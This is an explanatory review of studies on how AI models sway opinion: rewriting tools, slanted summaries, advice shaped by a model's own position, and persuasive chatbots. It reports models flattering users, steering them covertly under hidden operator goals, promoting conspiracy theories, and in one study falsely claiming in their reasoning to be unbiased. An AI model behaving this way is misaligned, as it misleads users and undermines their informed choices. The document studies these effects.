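For example, suppose stubbornness is 0.3, m is 0.8, the neutral point is 0.7 and the population's average opinion is 0.4. The average rewritten post then expresses an opinion of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46, so the one-off tilt is 0.06. In each round, a person's new opinion is 30 per cent their starting opinion, 56 per cent their friends' real opinions and 14 per cent the tool's neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the tool to an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone listens to and whose opinion stays the same.

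| Round | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.442 |
| 2 | 0.466 |
| 3 | 0.479 |
| 5 | 0.490 |
| 10 | 0.495 |

The first round moves the average by only 0.042, because people give friends' posts a weight of 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.06 is 0.042. In the second round, people write posts based on their slightly changed opinions, and the tool tilts those posts too. Each round adds 56 per cent as much as the round before, so the total approaches 0.042 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 0.095. In general, the lasting shift is the one-off tilt multiplied by:

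*(1 − λ) ÷ (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))*

In the example this is 0.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 1.6. A population that opposed the proposal on average ends up almost exactly in the middle. The formula is exact only if everyone uses the tool, is equally stubborn, and has the same total influence on others. The lasting shift is larger than the one-off tilt only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which means that friends' real opinions count for more in each round than a person's own starting opinion.

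To relax some of these conditions, the researchers simulated a network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts. They replaced the formula for rewriting with the changes that Gemma 3 12B had made to posts, and assumed that 60 per cent of users always used the tool. The lasting shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off tilt. Shifts were largest when users were not very stubborn, and when the population was almost evenly divided and the tool favoured the smaller side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

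The 8.9 is a maximum, and it is a ratio, so it can be large even when the shift is small. In the worked example, a gentler tool (m = 0.98) would have a one-off tilt of only 0.006. It would raise the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.2 but reduce the lasting shift from 0.095 to 0.013.

### How realistic the model is

Stubbornness matters most, and nobody knows its value for a real dispute such as the one over abortion. With everything else in the worked example unchanged, it has this effect:

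| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.193 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.007 |

A stubbornness of 0.3 means that friends' posts count for more than twice as much as a person's own starting opinion. That looks far too low for established political disputes. In the 2020 Meta experiments, large changes to people's feeds hardly affected their political attitudes. The experiments may have missed some of the influence that spreads between friends, but they still make values of 0.7 or more seem likelier for such disputes. Low stubbornness is more plausible for questions people have barely thought about, such as a new technology or an unfamiliar candidate.

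The share of posts that go through the tool is also uncertain. The low rate of editing in Röttger and colleagues' study suggests that people who use such a tool accept most of what it writes, though they might check more carefully when writing under their own names. But 60 per cent of users is a lot, especially since LinkedIn has withdrawn its own tool. If only one post in ten went through the tool in the worked example, the lasting shift would be 0.013, the same as with the gentler tool. However, people can also use tools from outside the social network. Even if they polish their posts with different companies' chatbots, they could still push opinion the same way, because models from different developers tilt posts in similar directions.

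Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran their simulations with a fairly heavy-handed model, Gemma 3 12B. It reversed the stance of posts against feminism more often than any of the other eight models, and about three times as often as GPT-5.6 Luna. Better models would probably produce smaller shifts, unless an operator deliberately slanted them through the system prompt.

The simulations also assume that readers give a rewritten post as much weight as one written without AI. Röttger and colleagues tested this on 7,996 new readers, and the AI versions moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The gap was 2.9 points for the paragraphs where the AI had changed the impression of the writer most, and there was no clear gap for those where it had changed it least. The researchers suggest that the distortion itself makes the text persuasive, but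 the models also changed weak paragraphs more than good ones, so some of the advantage may come from replacing bad writing. These readers didn't discount the AI's text, but they didn't know that AI had written it, and labels might make readers more sceptical.

The model of social influence doesn't specify how long a round lasts, so it could be a day or a year. If it is a year, elections, wars and newspapers will have changed people's opinions long before the tenth round. The operator will probably have replaced the tool by then too, perhaps with one that biases posts in another direction.

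The estimates could be too low because the equations leave out any effect of a rewritten post on the opinions of the user who publishes it. The autocomplete experiments suggest that people's opinions do shift when they write alongside the tool. If approving a rewritten post has a similar effect, the tool would influence its users directly as well as through their friends.

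## One-sided answers and advice

People also ask models for facts and advice, and an answer can sway their opinions without containing a false statement. A model can slant an answer by which facts it includes, where it puts them and how it words them.

### How true sentences can mislead

Suppose a city raises its minimum wage, and a year later economists report on its 200 restaurants:

- The lowest-paid workers earn 8 per cent more an hour.
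- Restaurants have cut those workers' hours by 2 per cent and raised menu prices by 3 per cent.
- Twelve restaurants have closed, compared with nine the year before.
- Rents rose too, so the economists can't tell how much the new wage contributed to any of this.

An assistant could turn this into either of two summaries:

- Favourable: "A year on, the lowest-paid workers earn 8 per cent more an hour, and 94 per cent of restaurants are still open. A few have closed, though rising rents may be to blame."
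- Critical: "Twelve restaurants shut in the year after the wage rise, a third more than the year before. The survivors have cut hours and put up prices. Hourly pay has grown, though it is unclear how much of that is due to the new law."

Both summaries are accurate. "94 per cent are still open" and "twelve shut" describe the same fact in different ways. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this equivalence framing, as opposed to emphasis framing, which makes some facts more prominent than others. The favourable summary omits the higher prices and shorter hours, while the critical one omits the size of the pay rise. Each opens with the best fact for its side and applies the economists' doubts only to the facts that don't suit it. The word "survivors" also makes a 6 per cent closure rate sound like a disaster. Neither summary mentions that weekly pay rose by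 almost 6 per cent (1.08 × 0.98 = 1.058), which is probably the figure a worker would want most.

The classic evidence that wording alone can change a choice comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72 per cent chose to save the 200 for certain. Another group of 155 had the same choice worded in terms of deaths: either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

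The effect is huge, but the participants had no earlier opinion about the disease and nothing else to read. Slanted wording often has a smaller effect outside such puzzles. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* cites a large survey experiment in which clickbait headlines did not measurably increase polarisation, distrust or false memories.

### Experiments with AI summaries

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested omission on 2,004 Americans. Each person saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. All pages on the same topic had the same twelve results: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most pages also had a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o, instructed to stress only the benefits or only the harms, wrote from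 those results.

People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the topic 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. The summaries only repeated information already on the page, so the difference came from which information they selected and made prominent. Summaries of harms also changed what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. However, participants couldn't click on the results, and they answered questions straight after reading. Some of the material was also false, including claims in favour of raw milk, so the study didn't test one-sided selection of true information alone.

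Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, used only accurate text. They had 1,912 Americans read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's account or a GPT-4o summary, then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

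| What people read | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, set to a conservative view | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, set to a liberal view | 3.67 |

The liberal instruction roughly doubled the shift GPT-4o produced by default, while the conservative one produced a shift of about the default's size in the opposite direction. The liberal version affected every group of readers, but the conservative version had a clear effect only on those who were already conservative. The differences are small and don't establish that GPT-4o's default text was the slanted one, since Wikipedia may have a slant of its own. *AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the study, calls the effects modest but warns that they could build up in people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment couldn't test this because nobody in it read more than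 two summaries.

In *Generating the Past* (2025), by Karell, Shu and colleagues, readers of AI-written history summaries scored higher on tests of factual knowledge than readers of Wikipedia articles. A good summary could therefore leave someone better informed and slightly more partisan, and they would have little reason to complain.

The largest reported effect is on shopping. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries changed the overall sentiment of their source in 26 per cent of cases, for example from neutral to negative. Seventy people then read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the original reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The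 researchers call this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62 per cent. They had chosen summaries that changed the framing drastically, so ordinary summaries presumably have much less effect.

A change in sentiment is not always a distortion, either. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), includes a long review of a Samsung tablet. The reviewer calls it fun, light and attractive, but complains about its storage and returns it. GPT-3.5's summary keeps the complaints and the return, mentions the choice of apps, and drops "light and attractive". The researchers count this as a change from neutral to negative, but a shopper might reasonably think the return was the main point.

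A summary's position also affects its influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with customer reviews and an AI summary. Ratings moved towards the summary by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but only 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. The researchers had reversed some summaries by hand, for instance changing a fast autofocus to a slow one, so they tested contradictory claims as well as slanted wording. Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16 per cent of cases, although it had moved their ratings more in about 28 per cent. Amazon puts its summary above the reviews, and many shoppers may never reach the reviews that could correct it.

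Summaries of online discussions can mislead people about what others think. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) tested such summaries on 144 people in *Narratives and Perspectives*. According to Wang and colleagues, the summaries made polarised threads look balanced, and showing the percentage of commenters who agreed drew people towards the majority. But Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* that summaries improved the quality of users' comments.

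These experiments mostly used summaries that someone had deliberately slanted or chosen for their slant. Ordinary summaries may be less biased than their sources. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that this was usually true of news summaries. But the tools gave a right-leaning summary to 9 per cent of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, and a left-leaning one to 6 per cent of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets. On immigration, 10 per cent of neutral articles got a left-leaning summary and 2 per cent got a right-leaning one.

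Repeated summarising removes much of what a reader needs to judge a claim. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), Ghafouri and Ferrara passed a short news story about library renovations through 100 successive AI rewrites. The story had 26 details, including a councilman's warning about cost overruns, and on average only 8.8 survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 rewrites. Names and places tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared. Few news stories go through even 20 models, but readers in these experiments found the final texts more credible and polished, so they are unlikely to notice the loss when it does happen.

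### Advice on questions with no right answer

Advice, unlike a summary, usually has no source that a reader can compare it with, and a model's own leanings may affect it. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models' preferences, including a preference for the company that made them, influenced the information they gave on practical questions. In one task involving rough numerical estimates, Claude models falsely claimed in their reasoning to be unbiased.

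Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured how far a model's own side affects its advice. The researchers, who work at Amazon, wrote or adapted 220 contested questions: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette and software choices, and 20 on how much to trust AI. Each had two opposing answers. They put every question to six models in four ways:

1. They made the model choose a side, which they treated as its own position.
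2. They asked it to argue for one side, then for the other.
3. A user said that someone had asked them the question, mentioned leaning towards one side, and asked for help thinking it through.
4. A user who had to make the decision personally asked for the same help.

Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4. A positive score means that the reply supported the side the adviser had itself chosen, and a negative score means that it supported the other side. For each question, one user leaned towards the model's side (the agreeing user) and one leaned against it (the disagreeing user). The two scores give two measures:

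*m = (score for agreeing user + score for disagreeing user) ÷ 2*

*d = (score for agreeing user − score for disagreeing user) ÷ 2*

The number m measures how much the model's own side shifts its answers, and d measures how much the user's lean shifts them. When forced to choose, Grok 4.6 opposed cancelling student debt on a large scale. It then answered "No" both to a user who favoured cancelling and to one who opposed it, and both replies scored +4. So m = (4 + 4) ÷ 2 = 4, and d = (4 − 4) ÷ 2 = 0. A model that told each user they were right would score +4 and −4, giving m = 0 and d = 4.

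The pull can be much less obvious. Claude Sonnet 5's own position was that asking a friend how much rent they pay is acceptable. It told a user who disagreed that a blanket rule against asking was "probably too absolute". When another user agreed with its position, it helped them refine their view. The replies scored +2 and +1.5, so m was 1.75 and d was −0.25. Both replies looked like balanced discussions, but they led the users towards the same answer.

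When Pradhan and colleagues simply asked for an argument, all six models argued either side at close to full strength (d averaged 3.87, and m was near zero). Companies commonly test for political bias in much this way, and all of these models would pass. They behaved very differently when a user asked for help with a policy question that someone else had raised:

| Model | Pull of its own side (m) | Pull of the user's lean (d) | Replies with no verdict |
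|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Pradhan and colleagues say that Grok overrides the user, but its average scores are less extreme than its answer on student debt. The average is 2.93 (m + d) for a user who agrees and 0.11 (m − d), almost neutral, for a user who disagrees. Grok must therefore have overridden users on some questions and agreed with them on others.

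Claude and Muse have similar results in the table, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Claude on only 4 per cent. Muse's policy advice evidently did not reflect those positions.

Models pushed their own side hardest on moral dilemmas. The researchers say every model pushed more than four times as hard on these as on policy questions, but that can't be right for Grok, which scored 1.52 on policy when the maximum score is 4. Pushing hard isn't necessarily a fault here. In one dilemma, an executive can secretly look at a competitor's confidential plans, and Claude advised against it whichever way the user leaned, as most people would want an adviser to do.

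### What the models disclosed

In the someone-else's-question version, 46 per cent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16 per cent when the user leaned the same way as the model. The shares giving one-sided praise to the opposing view were 36 and 4 per cent in the same two cases. So the model's position affects which arguments a user hears, even in replies that never tell the user they are wrong.

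The model did not disclose a view of its own in 85 per cent of the critical replies. Grok disclosed one in 1 per cent of its critical replies and Claude in 42 per cent. A reply counted as disclosing only if the model presented an opinion as its own, so some replies that didn't count still made the model's view clear, such as Grok's flat "No" on student debt. Users are worse off when a reply looks even-handed, as with the question about rent, because they don't know there is an opinion to discount.

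Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences between models to training, since every model could argue either side. This explanation is most convincing for Qwen and Muse, which they ran on their own machines. They reached the other four through outside services, which could in principle add instructions that the researchers never saw. Convovo's election test had found signs of such instructions in some requests to Grok.

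Models also did all the scoring. The two models that judged the replies' stance agreed closely, but they could make the same mistakes, and nobody checked them against human ratings. One was a Claude model and the other a GPT model, so each scored some replies from its own model family. The researchers used only one English wording for each kind of request, and every simulated user stated a leaning, which many real users don't. Most importantly, no people took part, so the study can't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

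### Looking inside the models

As a model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to make predictions from these numbers. Pradhan and colleagues trained probes on the activations of the three open-weight models (Ministral, Qwen and Muse) to predict whether the user leaned toward the side the model had chosen when forced to pick one.

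Ministral nearly always followed the user on policy questions, so its replies revealed almost nothing about its own side. The probe still identified that side correctly 88 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 53 per cent, so the model contained this information even when it had no visible effect on the text.

A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so the researchers also altered the activations, pushing them away from the model's own side while it wrote. Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76, so it now argued against the position it had chosen. Ministral reversed too. The strongest push garbled about half of its replies, but a push half as strong left 96 per cent of them usable and moved them in the same direction. Muse hardly changed. A random push of the same size did not reverse the advice, and the targeted push had little effect when the models were arguing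 a side they had been given.

This is good evidence that an internal signal of agreement or disagreement shapes the advice Qwen and Ministral give, though it doesn't show that they have beliefs in the human sense. Pradhan and colleagues suggest using the technique to remove a model's opinion from its advice. An operator could presumably also use it to add an opinion, much as Anthropic steered Claude towards talking about the Golden Gate Bridge.

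### Models that echo the user

A model that doesn't favour one side overall can still give bad advice. On policy, Ministral's replies averaged +3.34 for users who shared its position and −2.74 for those who didn't, so two neighbours who disagree about student debt would probably both hear that they had a strong case. Researchers call this excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. It wouldn't show up as directional bias, because the tilts largely cancel across users, but each neighbour could become more certain without hearing a serious objection.

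Research on sycophancy, unlike Pradhan and colleagues' study, has measured effects on people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than humans did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, people who used a sycophantic model became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

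They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An operator who trains a model on users' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to. If the operator knowingly kept the flattery because it brings people back, that would be manipulation on Klenk's account.

On policy questions, Claude and Muse mostly avoided pushing a view or echoing the user's by not reaching a verdict, which doesn't much help someone who has to decide. A model could instead give the best case for each side, then say which it favours and that this is its own view. Claude's record suggests that models can learn to disclose more, but disclosure may not weaken their influence much. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which warning people that a model was sycophantic changed their opinion of the model but didn't reliably reduce its effect on them.

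## Conversations that argue for a side

Pradhan and colleagues only asked their models for advice. An operator could instead tell a model to persuade its users, and researchers have now tested this in experiments with more than 100,000 people. In most of these experiments the chatbot argued openly for one side, so they are a poor test of manipulation, though they do give a good measure of how much a single conversation can change someone's views.

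### How far people move

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that argued for an assigned side, and rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. In the average set-up, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's side than people who had no such conversation. Among those who had disagreed at the start, the shift was 15.2 points. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

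Opinions of well-known candidates seem harder to move. Hause Lin, David Rand and others tested chatbots during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points (The Star's *Studies*, 2025). The US effect may be smaller because most voters had made up their minds about Trump long before.

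*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. In one test, the chatbot argued against raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. It typically wrote 614 words while the participant typed 68. The chats raised the share of people opposed to the increase by 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 points for a video advertisement in an earlier study. On university fees for illegal immigrants, where the researchers tested both side by side, chatbots shifted opinion by 20.3 points and a video by 13.5. The videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, so some of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer.

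Chatbots were also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. In text chats, the debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and a Claude model raised it by 21 pence.

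An operator doesn't need a leading model to get results like these. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight Llama model write at least 12 versions of each reply and a second model choose the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the effect of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI released in August 2024.

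### Facts, accurate or not

The most persuasive chatbots supplied a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions in 2025, including telling stories and appealing to the person's moral values. An instruction to give facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

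The contest with the debaters is better evidence that quantity matters. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The limit may also have changed other things about the conversation. Telling a model to give more facts doesn't help every model, and Chen and colleagues found that it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

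In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share from 78 to 62 per cent, probably because a model that has to produce 25 supporting facts will run out of good ones. Falsehood itself didn't seem to persuade people, since telling a Llama model to make things up did not increase its effect.

People were bad at noticing these errors. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, so a chatbot that lists facts may look like a rational persuader even when its evidence is bad.

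The effect doesn't depend much on people thinking of AI as an authority. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which a model argued against poorly supported beliefs held by 955 people. It was about equally persuasive whether the researchers presented it as an AI or as a human expert. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when it was said to be politically biased. An operator with a political aim would therefore gain more by hiding that aim than by hiding that the intermediary is an AI.

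### Personalisation

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a chatbot's arguments added only 0.43 points on average to their persuasive effect, and no method added more than 1. Many people fear this kind of tailoring because it could target each user's weak spots. The study tested three methods, which were putting the person's opinion and their reasons for it into the prompt, training models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and using the same details to pick the most promising reply.

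Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear benefit from interaction either, which conflicts with the larger British experiments. Sandra Matz and colleagues, however, found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were more persuasive. Different ways of personalising may partly explain the disagreement about tailoring.

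The models in the British experiments were given at most one stated opinion, a short explanation and nine personal details about each participant. After a year of use, ChatGPT's memory can include a user's job, illnesses and arguments with their family. An operator could use such a record to choose a moment when the user is worried or undecided, and a test that assigns topics at random can't measure the effect of that timing. The small effect of personalisation in these experiments is therefore good evidence about political arguments aimed at strangers, but weaker evidence about long-term users.

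### How long the shift lasts

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 British experiments still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift. About a third of the shift remained in the election experiments, according to Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

The longest follow-up was in the contest with the debaters, where Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and 2,782 gave a new rating. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In the charity test, neither the model nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

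The shift seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost 60 per cent of the remaining shift every month, about 0.01 per cent would be left after ten months, but about a seventh remained. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments.

All of these studies measured the effect of one or two conversations, but people return to assistants every week. Suppose that a monthly chat moved someone by 10 points, and that 40 per cent of the accumulated shift remained by the next chat. The shift would eventually level off at about 17 points just after each chat and about 7 just before the next. Regular use could therefore sustain an effect that would otherwise fade. However, no one in these experiments had monthly chats, and people may become harder to persuade after hearing the same case several times.

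### Chatbots with a hidden goal

The participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Google DeepMind came closer to the situation of an ordinary user in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Participants considered a public policy, divided imaginary savings between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. The researchers assigned each person to one of three conditions:

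- A control group read cards whose arguments favoured one option.
- A second group discussed the choice with a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told the model not to invent information or deceive.
- A third group's model had the same kind of goal, along with instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency.

The second condition is close to what a bank might write in a system prompt if it wanted to sell a fund without telling outright lies. This table shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way ended up on the promoted side, worked out from the published counts and odds ratios:

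| Subject | One-sided cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance and policy, the hidden goal accounted for nearly all of the effect, and the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance. The tactics clearly helped in health, where the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Participants found the chatbot repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical advice. The finance model also affected decisions about real money. About 60 per cent of people who had talked to either version staked a small bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52 per cent of the control group.

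Participants generally did not realize that the model was trying to steer them. On a scale from 1 to 5, those whose model had only a hidden goal rated it 3.7 on average for being balanced and objective about policy, and 3.6 about finance. They also leaned toward agreeing that its main priority was helping them make the best decision. They were more suspicious about health, where the average rating for balance was 2.5.

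In the policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues had another model search the replies for manipulative tactics. It found them in 30.3 per cent of replies when the instructions called for them, and in 8.8 per cent when they didn't. Although the instructions more than tripled the share of manipulative replies, they won over hardly any more people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while blaming another group and casting doubt on outside sources were associated with more. These correlations don't establish which tactics work, because a model may appeal to fear only when someone is already resisting. In borderline cases, the model that labelled the replies also agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time.

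The comparison with cards makes the size of the effect hard to interpret. The cards were one-sided too, so the table probably understates the effect of a hidden goal compared with balanced information. But a conversation of at least five exchanges holds people's attention better than six cards, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

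In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could spot conversations that change people's beliefs. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice about topics such as loneliness, investing or whether to trust companies with their data. In some chats, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as encouraging emotional dependence or unnecessary spending, and in others it had a benign one. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

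The researchers then applied nine measures from earlier work on detecting deception, manipulation and persuasion. Eight had no significant relation to how far beliefs moved. The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. Models did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, when the researchers asked them directly to predict each person's new rating.

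Noise in people's ratings may partly explain the poor result. Half of the participants barely moved or moved away from the model's goal, and the main test counted a 10-point shift away from that goal the same as a 10-point shift towards it. Even a perfect detector of manipulation could have done badly. Still, the result agrees with DeepMind's. Someone who reads transcripts looking for threats and flattery may miss a calm, selective answer that changes more minds.

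Shen and colleagues also summarise a 2025 experiment by Sahand Sabour and others, in which chatbots with hidden objectives moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots given only a hidden incentive were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies. Together with DeepMind's results for finance and policy, this suggests that an operator can get most of the effect by giving the model a goal, without telling it to manipulate users.

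### Arguing for conspiracy theories

If true claims were naturally more convincing than false ones, an operator would find it harder to mislead people than to inform them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking software later rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

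| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models raised belief in conspiracy theories about as readily as they lowered it, and GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference. People rated the conspiratorial GPT-4o as no more biased than the truthful one and said they had learned more from it. In the first experiment, it also increased their trust in AI more than the truthful one did.

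Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its effect by about two-thirds when it promoted a theory, but did not clearly reduce its effect when it argued against one. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, often because the facts led it to argue against the theory instead. OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without that instruction. It promoted the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. A developer can therefore build a model that is much harder to misuse, but an operator can delete the accuracy instruction from the system prompt.

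Accurate claims can also mislead people. In each of Costello and colleagues' three GPT-4o experiments, the quarter of conspiratorial conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The models picked suggestive facts and left out the context, as the bank's assistant does when it describes a pension fund without mentioning its fees.

Corrections worked very well. After the conspiratorial chat in the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came minutes later from someone who knew exactly what the model had said, and users of a slanted assistant normally aren't told that it has misled them.

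People were also more cautious in public than in private. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after talking to one of the four newest models. The share who would publish a post supporting a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the model argued against it, and rose by at most 9 points when the model argued for it. False beliefs that people pick up from a chatbot may therefore spread less than the change in belief suggests, at least when the belief carries a stigma, unlike a slanted opinion about the minimum wage.

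### Why everyday effects may be smaller

Nearly everyone in these experiments had joined a paid online study, and the researchers gave them a topic and a chatbot to discuss it with. Outside a study, people can close the window, talk about something else or never raise politics. Both teams led by Hackenburg warn that long, fact-filled political conversations may be rare in ordinary life. Volunteers may also be more open to persuasion than people who would refuse.

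Participants might have changed their ratings to please the researchers, but this can't explain all the results. A wish to please probably wouldn't still affect ratings ten months later, and Costello and colleagues' participants willingly reported a new belief but declined to post about it. Attention is a more serious problem, because election messages normally compete with work, family and a lot of other political material, and the experiments removed most of this competition.

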